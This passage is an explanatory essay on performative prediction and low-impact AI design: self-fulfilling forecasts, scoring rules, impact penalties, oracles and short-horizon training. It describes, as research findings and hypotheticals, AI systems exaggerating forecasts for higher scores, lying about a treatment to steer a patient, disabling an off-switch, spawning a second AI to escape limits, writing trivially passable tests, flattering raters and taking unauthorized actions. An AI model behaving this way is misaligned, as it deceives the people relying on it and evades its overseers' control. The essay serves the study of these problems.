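With 1,000 people in each group this is about 2.2 points, which would hide a one-point change. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change and only a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. For that, the change has to be about 2.8 times the typical chance difference:

0.01 = 2.8 × √(0.5/n)

The answer is about 40,000 people per group. A five-point change would need only about 1,600 per group, while a change of a tenth of a point would need about four million. Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that, however clever the method, errors in estimating how often a yes-or-no event happens can't shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of cases, unless the forecaster knows something more about the event.

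An assistant with 1.2 billion weekly users can collect this many cases. If one user in 10,000 asks about the subscription each week, it has enough for both groups in five days and can move on to the next wording. A social media feed can do the same. The agent still has to see the result, which is easier for a purchase than for a vote. It also has to guard against chance results, because about five in every hundred useless wordings it tests will appear to make a difference.

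Records of past behaviour are a poor substitute for such tests because they don't show how people would have reacted to something other than what they saw. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) accordingly distinguishes a company that fits its predictions to existing data from one that changes its users' behaviour to suit itself. The second company needs randomized tests or an explicit model of how people respond.

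Nobody can run such tests on a revolution. Even if historians found 200 comparable crises, half of them with a particular kind of trigger, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more in how often the outcome occurred. The crises with the trigger would probably also differ from the rest in other ways, because nobody assigned the triggers at random.

### Using those lessons on a unique event

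A capable system might be able to steer a revolution without having seen the same one before. Doctors treat patients they have never met, and the scientists who steered an old probe to a comet had never flown that route. A unique political crisis is also made up of familiar events, such as a viewer hearing some news or an officer waiting for orders. An agent that has watched millions of people react to news could predict each of these events better than any human adviser. AI systems already match the best human forecasters on questions about one-off events.

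This reply rules out the claim that an agent can learn nothing about unique events. But the small effects that an agent learns from many cases rarely change the outcome of a single one. A wording that raises the chance of an official's agreement from 50 to 51 percent changes the decision one time in a hundred. To steer one decision, the agent needs a large effect that carries over to new circumstances. The probe's controllers could rely on gravity to work the same way everywhere, but a joke that wins over one crowd may offend the next. The agent would also have to know how the familiar parts of the situation combine in this case, including thresholds that people hide from one another.

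Political parties, fact-checkers and rival AI systems can also counter the agent's messages. A persistent bias is fairly easy to detect. If a model should recommend two equally good products equally often but recommends one of them 51 percent of the time, an auditor could discover this from about 20,000 answers, without observing any customers.

Opponents' pushback helps less in a crisis that is over within hours. Relying on it also assumes that the opponents are about as capable as the agent and notice what it is doing. A model that could tell an auditor from a customer might hide its bias from the auditor, and opponents that use the same model might share that bias.

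### Forecasts that change their own outcome

An agent can influence people by publishing a forecast, without saying anything false or giving advice. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may switch to it and fill it up. If a video service expects a visitor to like a film, it puts the film at the top of the page, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Researchers call this performative prediction. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes it as common wherever a model's predictions concern people. Sometimes the prediction is meant to change the outcome, as when a doctor predicts a disease in the hope of preventing it.

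In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this makes accurate economic forecasting impossible, because people act on a published forecast and so change what it was about. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a forecaster can allow for this effect. Suppose 90 percent of a town would go to the beach if they expected it to be empty, and each percentage point in the forecast attendance puts off half a point of them. A forecast of 90 percent would bring only 45 percent. To find a forecast that comes true, the forecaster solves

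x = 90 − 0.5x

and publishes 60 percent, and 60 percent go.

Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion that year for election forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell his argument in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. It uses a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 100 percent. Forecasts come true on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. If small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome, the outcomes form an unbroken line from the left edge of the square to the right edge. Any such line must touch the diagonal, so at least one forecast will come true.

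The argument fails if a small change in the forecast can make the outcome jump. If everyone stayed home when the forecast was 50 percent or more and went when it was lower, no forecast would come true. Perdomo proves that a forecaster that keeps learning from results can still be right on average. Here, it could switch at random between forecasts of 49.9 and 50.1 percent. Attendance would average about 50 percent, as forecast, but the beach would be either packed or empty, and the forecast wouldn't help anyone decide whether to go. Perdomo warns that forecasts can pass every such test of accuracy while explaining none of the variation in what happens.

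Finding the right forecast also takes a lot of knowledge. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how far people will believe the forecast. In his own model, this knowledge matters less when many people do the opposite of what they expect from others, as drivers do when they avoid a traffic jam. When nearly everyone does what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a fully believed forecast can make itself true, and the main obstacle is the forecaster's credibility. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

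### Two forecasts that would both come true

Sometimes more than one forecast would come true, and the forecaster can choose between them. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank. Readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the actual probability of a run becomes

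p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

| Published probability | Actual probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 47.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 71.8% |
| 90% | 90% |

A graph of the resulting probability against the published forecast is a shallow S-shaped curve that crosses the diagonal at 10, 60 and 90 percent, so any of these three forecasts would be accurate. Only 10 and 90 percent are stable. If the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the probability that results, a forecast that starts at 50 percent falls to 10, and one that starts at 70 percent rises to 90. Near 10 percent, each update shrinks the forecast's distance from 10 to about 0.4 times what it was. Near 60 percent, each update increases the distance from 60 to about 1.2 times what it was, so the forecast moves away unless it is exactly 60 percent.

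Suppose the newspaper rewards the AI only for accuracy, measured by the average squared error. At 90 percent, the error is 0.1 if the run happens and 0.9 if it doesn't, which gives an average of

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

At 10 percent, the average error is also 0.09, so the AI has no reason to prefer the forecast that leaves the bank standing. If the upper stable value were 95 percent instead of 90, the average error at that value would be only about 0.05, and the AI would have a reason to prefer the run.

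The AI could score even better by exaggerating. If it announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run rises to 94.6 percent and the average squared error falls to 0.054, lower than for any other forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that a reward for accuracy that makes honesty the best policy when forecasts have no influence can favor dishonesty when they do. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

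For yes-or-no questions, a reward can be designed so that the forecast that earns the most is as close to the truth as one likes, provided there is a limit to how strongly the outcome reacts to the forecast. However, the stakes then differ enormously from one probability to another, and the AI still prefers either the highest or the lowest of the forecasts that would come true. For questions with three or more possible answers, no reward of this kind can guarantee near-honesty.

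The AI can select the outcome by publishing one number. Readers amplify its effect, and the outcome lasts without further intervention because the forecast is true. But the AI has to know the curve, and the newspaper's readers have to believe the forecast. A rival newspaper that published 10 percent would weaken the effect, and deposit insurance could flatten the curve until only the low value was left.

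Ordinary training doesn't teach an AI to influence events through its predictions, because the events it predicts have already happened. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways an AI could come to do so anyway. A model might compare possible forecasts by their expected scores, or apply what it learned from past data to a situation where it can detect its own influence. Developers or competition might also select the models that score best in use, which could be the ones that make events more predictable. Some future training method might reward influence more directly.

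### Learning, steering and performative power

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) brought these ideas into machine learning, where a model makes separate predictions about many people. A bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan also changes who applies and what they write on the form. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research that followed, describes the central task as finding models that work well on the data that results from using them.

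Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of success. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it produces, so retraining gives its owner no reason to change it. It is performatively optimal if its error is the lowest possible once its own influence counts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where nothing one hears challenges one's beliefs. They split a new model's error into two parts:

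error = (error on today's data) + (change in error because the model changes the data)

A company can reduce the first part by learning about people as they are. It can reduce the second only by changing them, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering.

How much a company can gain from steering depends on what Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner call performative power, which is the most the company could change users' behaviour, on average, by changing its system. In their model, a monopoly has the most power, and it has more if it can tailor predictions to each user. If two companies' services are perfect substitutes, neither company has any.

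Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured part of this power for search engines in *An engine not a camera* (2024). More than 80 people installed a browser extension that secretly rearranged some of their search results at random, and it recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut clicks on it by 42 percent, and moving it down two cut them by more than half. When the page also had advertisements or shopping boxes, the reduction reached 66 percent.

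The researchers had a real dispute in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. Suppose a rival service gets 80 percent of its search visitors through Google, and 70 percent of those come when it is in one of the top two places. If Google can divert 66 percent of clicks at the top, and a fifth less than that on average over the two places, it controls about

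0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30 percent

of the rival's visitors from search. It could do this just by changing the order of true results.

These effects are large for a change that most users would never notice, but they are effects on clicks, and changing what people click is very different from changing their opinions or votes. Performative power also measures only how much people's behavior changes, not whether it changes in the way the company wants.

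AI assistants may have more power than search engines because they often give one answer instead of a page of links. Competition limits this power only as far as users can easily switch. A user can ask another chatbot the same question in seconds, but an agent that already has access to someone's email, calendar and passwords is much harder to replace.

### Forecasters that gain nothing from their influence

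One way to stop a forecaster from choosing among self-fulfilling answers is to ask it what would happen if nobody read its forecast. The forecast can't influence that hypothetical world, but it may be inaccurate for the real one, where people do read it.

Another option is to change how the forecaster learns. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some training methods treat the outcome as fixed while they adjust the forecast, then observe the new outcome and adjust again. Under suitable conditions, the forecast settles at a value that comes true, without the forecaster ever choosing that value because it would score well. In the bank example, however, a forecaster that starts at 50 percent ends at 10, and one that starts at 70 ends at 90. Whoever sets the starting point might therefore choose the outcome, even though the AI no longer does. A prediction market with many small traders also tends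 towards forecasts that come true, because no trader has enough influence to gain much from moving the outcome.

Hudson considers asking the AI what would happen under each action the reader might take. The reader's reaction then can't invalidate the forecast, but the AI can influence which action the reader takes. Suppose a new treatment works half the time and an old one a quarter of the time. The AI scores better on events that are easier to predict, and the old treatment's result is easier to predict because it usually fails. If the AI falsely reports that the new treatment works only 20 percent of the time, the patient chooses the old one, the AI gets a higher score, and the lie goes undiscovered because nobody tries the new treatment.

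Hudson proposes asking two or more AIs and scoring each by how much more accurate it is than the others. An AI then gains nothing by pushing the patient towards the predictable treatment, because that makes the task equally easy for its rivals. If one AI lies about the new treatment, another can score higher by telling the truth about it. Hudson proves that, when all the AIs know the true probabilities, the patient ends up with the better treatment. In small simulations, this kind of training also removed manipulative habits that models had already learned. The method takes away the reward for manipulation but not the ability, so it would not restrain an AI that cared about the patient's choice for some other reason.

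## What this means for AI systems designed to have little impact

Hudson's scoring method applies only to forecasts, but the penalty in a low-impact AI has to work for any task. Since every action changes the distant future somehow, the penalty has to distinguish an ordinary answer from one that people will amplify into a large effect.

Suppose a newspaper editor asks an AI to name one bank as an example for an article on how banks lend out deposits. Alder Bank and Birch Bank are equally good examples, but Birch's depositors are nervous, and the AI thinks naming Birch would probably start a run and a panic in bank shares. The chance of a run on Birch this year is 5 percent if the article names Alder or no bank, and 60 percent if it names Birch.

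### Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein write the penalized score as

total score = task score − μR

R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets how much impact matters compared with the task. To calculate R, the designers describe the world with a huge number of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates the probability of each combination of values with the AI on and with it off, and R is the largest difference between the two probabilities. If the only variable is whether Birch has a run, naming Birch gives an R of 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, and naming Alder gives 0. The two answers are equally good for the task, so even a tiny μ makes the AI choose Alder.

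Adding variables can weaken this penalty. If the designers add variables that have nothing to do with banks and have 1,000 equally likely combinations of values, the chance of a run is spread over those combinations, and the largest difference falls to 0.00055. This matters because Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables. Adding up the differences instead of taking the largest would avoid the problem, and they mention that softer versions of their rule could work.

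The penalty also depends on what the designers compare:

| Comparison | R for naming Alder | R for naming Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a run on Birch with the AI on, and with it off | 0 | 0.55 |
| The same, but with the AI off, a random message generator happens to send the same answer | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but with the AI off, somebody picks one of the two banks at random | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Number of banks that have a run this year | 0 | 0 |

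Armstrong and Levinstein consider the random message generator because any useful answer has effects, and an AI penalized for all of them might never say anything. But the name Birch would start a run whoever sent it, so the AI is not penalized for choosing it.

They also suggest comparing the AI's advice with randomly chosen advice that turned out equally well. A random choice between the two banks would lead to a run on Birch 32.5 percent of the time. Naming Alder lowers that chance by as much as naming Birch raises it, so the AI incurs the same penalty for naming either bank, which it could avoid by tossing a coin to choose between them.

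The table's last row assumes that exactly one of the country's 20 similar banks has a run each year, and that the AI's answer affects only which one. This row follows a case in Daniel Filan's *test cases for impact regularisation methods*, where an AI has to cool a data centre. Whatever the AI does will cause some hurricanes and prevent others, leaving the total about the same. It could cool the building normally, or it could direct hurricanes at industrial countries to stop them emitting the greenhouse gases that make its job harder. If the designers count only the number of hurricanes, the two plans have the same impact. If they track every air molecule, both plans have enormous impacts. The designers have to think of a variable between these extremes, such as where the hurricanes strike or which bank has the run.

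Armstrong and Levinstein also propose asking how much knowing that the AI was on would help someone predict the future, compared with knowing other facts. In a calm market, the AI's answer would stand out. But if a queue outside one branch or a careless remark on television could also start a run on Birch, the answer is only one such fact among many and may count as low impact. Yet these are the conditions in which a short message can do the most damage.

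They would also count a change as small if it disappears into a chaotic process, so that nobody could later tell whether the AI had been switched on. A fall in share prices that reversed within a week might qualify, however much money the sellers lost.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by how much an action changes what the AI itself could achieve. The designers give the AI a set of extra goals that it does not pursue. For each goal i, Qᵢ is how well the AI could do at that goal from now on if it tried. The penalty for an action is

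Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

divided by the sum of the Qᵢ for doing nothing, so that the units don't matter. Knocking over a vase makes every goal that involves the vase harder, so the AI tends to walk round it. The penalty covers gains as well as losses, which discourages the AI from acquiring power or disabling its off-switch.

In simulations on small grids, five randomly generated extra goals were enough to prevent side effects, even though they weren't chosen to resemble what people care about. But on a small grid, nearly every goal depends on the same few squares. If an AI that writes text has extra goals such as composing poems or solving equations, it can do these as well after a bank run as before, so a penalty based on those goals wouldn't discourage it from causing one.

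Suppose one of the extra goals is to keep Birch open. The AI might still incur almost no penalty for naming Birch, because the article doesn't come out until tomorrow. If it tried to keep Birch open, it could tell the editor tonight to use Alder instead, so naming Birch has hardly reduced its ability to do so.

Turner and colleagues found this weakness with an AI that will be switched off in two steps unless it disables the switch. The penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is only 1, because if the AI did nothing then, it could still disable the switch at the second. With their settings, the penalty would be 250 if the result were compared with actually being switched off. Their solution is to simulate several steps in which the AI takes the action and then does nothing, and compare them with doing nothing throughout. This comparison would show the run on Birch, provided the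 simulation is accurate and continues until after the article appears.

Naiff and Goel discuss another loophole. The penalty covers only the AI's own abilities, so an AI could get around a limit on its power by creating a second AI that acts independently. An AI that only writes text could do this by supplying code for someone else to run.

### Cancelling side effects

A penalty for changing the world can also encourage an AI to interfere more. Yudkowsky objects on Arbital that an AI might cure cancer and then kill enough people to keep annual deaths at the level expected without the cure. If the editor insisted on using Birch, the AI could lower its penalty by steering depositors with false good news about the bank, hiding the disturbance by returning deposits to their expected level. In a more extreme example on the same page, the AI builds a weather-control system so that its later actions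 no longer disturb the weather.

Turner and colleagues avoid some of this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. An older method compares it with a world where the AI never acted. With that method, a robot that earned a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt might break it afterwards, because the vase would have broken if the robot had never acted. The newer comparison removes this reason to break the vase.

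However, their comparison can also discourage an AI from correcting its mistakes. Suppose the AI names Birch and only then learns that the depositors are nervous. Warning the editor would cut the chance of a run from 60 percent to 5 percent, but the AI would be penalized because that is a large change compared with staying silent. Filan gives the example of an AI that has almost finished building a nuclear power station but has not yet added the safety features. The AI incurs no penalty for doing nothing, even though the station will soon leak radiation.

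### Disturbing and selecting

An AI disturbs the banking system even if it names Birch without knowing about the nervous depositors, or picks it by coin flip. If it names Birch because it foresees the run, it is choosing that disturbance because of the result.

The difference between ignoring an outcome and selecting for it grows over many decisions. Suppose an AI's answers settle 1,000 evenly balanced matters, each of which will go to one of two political parties. If the AI ignores the parties, each will win about 500, give or take 16. If it selects for one party, that party can win all 1,000. Filan has this worry about treating Armstrong and Levinstein's election breakfast example as low impact, because an AI that can influence many close calls might put too much selection pressure on important features of the world.

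A penalty based on what the AI foresees doesn't separate the two cases cleanly. An AI that knows about the nervous depositors incurs the same penalty for naming Birch whether it wants the run or not. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the motive instead. Designers identify the parts of the world that the AI should not use as a means to an end, such as people's political beliefs or the price of a share. The researchers call these parts "delicate". The designers then score the AI's actions as if the delicate parts had developed as they would have by default.

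In the simplest test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. The modified agent takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the person stays where they are. If the person falls in by accident, the modified agent takes the short path.

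Suppose the AI in the bank example is rewarded for the number of people who read the article, which is normally 100,000 but 300,000 if there is a run on Birch. It can expect 110,000 readers if it names Alder and 220,000 if it names Birch. If its designers calculate its score using a 5 percent chance of a run whichever bank it names, both answers score 110,000, and it no longer has a reason to prefer Birch.

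The AI has no reason to avoid Birch either. If it breaks ties at random, it will still name Birch half the time, knowing that a run is likely to follow. Penalizing the run would make the AI favor Alder, but would also give it a reason to manage the depositors' behavior. A designer can therefore discourage selection without penalizing disturbances, but this makes the AI safe only if its unplanned disturbances are usually harmless.

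Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a system with that property stable, and compare it to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a hammer. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. A bank with nervous, uninsured depositors is unstable. So was their simulation of a website that recommends articles, because users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive to change users' tastes slowed the change without noticeably reducing accuracy, but even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat.

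The AI can deliberately choose an answer that causes a run on Birch only if it knows that the editor will publish the answer and that Birch's depositors are nervous, and if it gains something from a run. Keeping the news from it would help, but would also make it a worse adviser. Training can also favour answers that have such effects, even if the AI knows none of this. In the website simulation, the experimenters repeatedly copied the most successful recommenders and discarded the least successful, which favoured those that made users more predictable. A penalty based on the AI's own forecasts would miss effects that arise this way. But training can only select for effects that occur often, so an AI would have to understand the situation to steer depositors into a one-off panic.

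### Answers from a short list

Another approach is to limit what the AI can say or what it gains by saying it. Researchers call an AI that only answers questions an oracle. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe an oracle that can only choose from a short list of human-approved answers. They worried that an AI might talk someone into releasing it, and a plain yes or no is very unlikely to do that.

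A short list gives much less protection against amplification, because it limits how many outcomes the AI can choose among but not how different those outcomes are. The editor's list has only two names, and one of them starts a run. To prevent the run, whoever approves the list has to foresee it.

Using several oracles can also defeat the limit. Two oracles that each choose from 32 answers can together send 1,024 different messages, some of which might be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke would therefore allow several oracles only if people can check and reward each answer before asking for the next.

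The list can still help with some difficult questions. A funder looking for the most promising of several research projects could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. But the oracle can't explain its answer or suggest a project that nobody has listed. Armstrong later offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such systems, and accepted in *Contest* that users could not clarify what they meant through long discussions.

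### Objectives that end with the answer

An AI can also be trained to ignore everything that happens after its answer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested such a method on language models in *MONA*. The model receives its reward straight after each step. The reward can depend on an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be, but not on what actually happens later.

In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. With the short-horizon method, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote much better programs.

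If the editor rates the AI's answer before the article appears, a run on Birch can't improve the rating. The AI could still learn to flatter the editor, because that takes only one step. The method also can't remove goals that the AI acquired in some other way.

The method's drawback is that the AI can't learn strategies whose value nobody can see in advance. The Go program AlphaGo once made a brilliant move that top players at first took for a blunder, and an overseer would have given it a low rating. In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues advised against using the method on the AI systems of the time, because the risks from them were limited.

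### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design rewards the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. For example, a random device might hide 1 answer in 100. A computer stores the hidden answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy once the outcome is known. In the other 99 cases, the oracle gets no reward and is switched off before anyone sees the answer.

The oracle does best to answer 5 percent when asked how likely a run on Birch is. A higher figure might start a run, but only if people read it, and in that case the oracle gets no reward.

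To show how wrong such an answer can be once people do read it, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit to 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the network learned to forecast 6, but publishing this raised the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

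A forecast that ignores its own influence is better for warnings, because a city that asks about floods wants to know what will happen if nobody acts on the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point and proposes a version in which answers go unread only in the AI's internal model. People could read every real answer, though the design depends on that model being right.

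The original design is also slow, since the oracle learns from only 1 question in 100. The design can't help the editor, because no automatic measurement shows whether a bank is a good example. People also have to do without any answer that is hidden. If they ask a second oracle the same question, the first might take the effects of the second one's answer into account.

Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect that people would ask again in different words. They also imagine two companies whose oracles both forecast the price of computer chips. Each oracle accounts for the other's influence but not its own, and together they may settle on a self-fulfilling forecast.

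Recent proposals try to let people read the AI's answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a training process in which the predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers but is never optimized for them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) describes an oracle that gives a set of forecasts, so it never has to pick one of several that would come true. Readers would then have to decide which forecast to act on.

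### Current language models

Developers first train a language model to predict text that people have already written, which resembles the unread-answer design. They then train it on people's ratings of single answers, which resembles the short-horizon design. This second stage has the same weakness as that design, because models can learn to say what people want to hear.

Training on long tasks is different because the reward depends on how the whole task turns out, so it can reinforce anything the model did along the way. According to *AI Safety* (2026), developers also reward current frontier models for the effects of their predictions after release. Everyday use also differs from the short-list design, since people want chatbots to write at length on any subject.

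Some researchers are adapting impact measures to current models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the extra goals of attainable utility preservation with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models. A program compares each action's scores with those of a cautious default and penalizes the differences. It raises the penalty's weight after a harmful action and lowers it after a harmless one. If the target harm rate is 5 percent, one harmful action raises the weight as much as 19 harmless ones lower it.

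Overman and Bayati tested this on text-based games and on programming tasks, where they used a strong model that was deliberately misaligned. The rate of violations stayed close to the target in both. The method suits small harms that happen often. It would not help much with the run on Birch, because overseers who didn't foresee the run would score the two banks alike, and the penalty's weight would rise only after the damage.

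Current agents also cause many side effects without any amplification. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of runs, the agent did something unauthorized, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8 percent when the request was ambiguous. Every task specified what the agent was allowed to do, so a program could detect these errors from the record of the agent's actions, but it would find nothing wrong in a similar record of an agent that named Birch.
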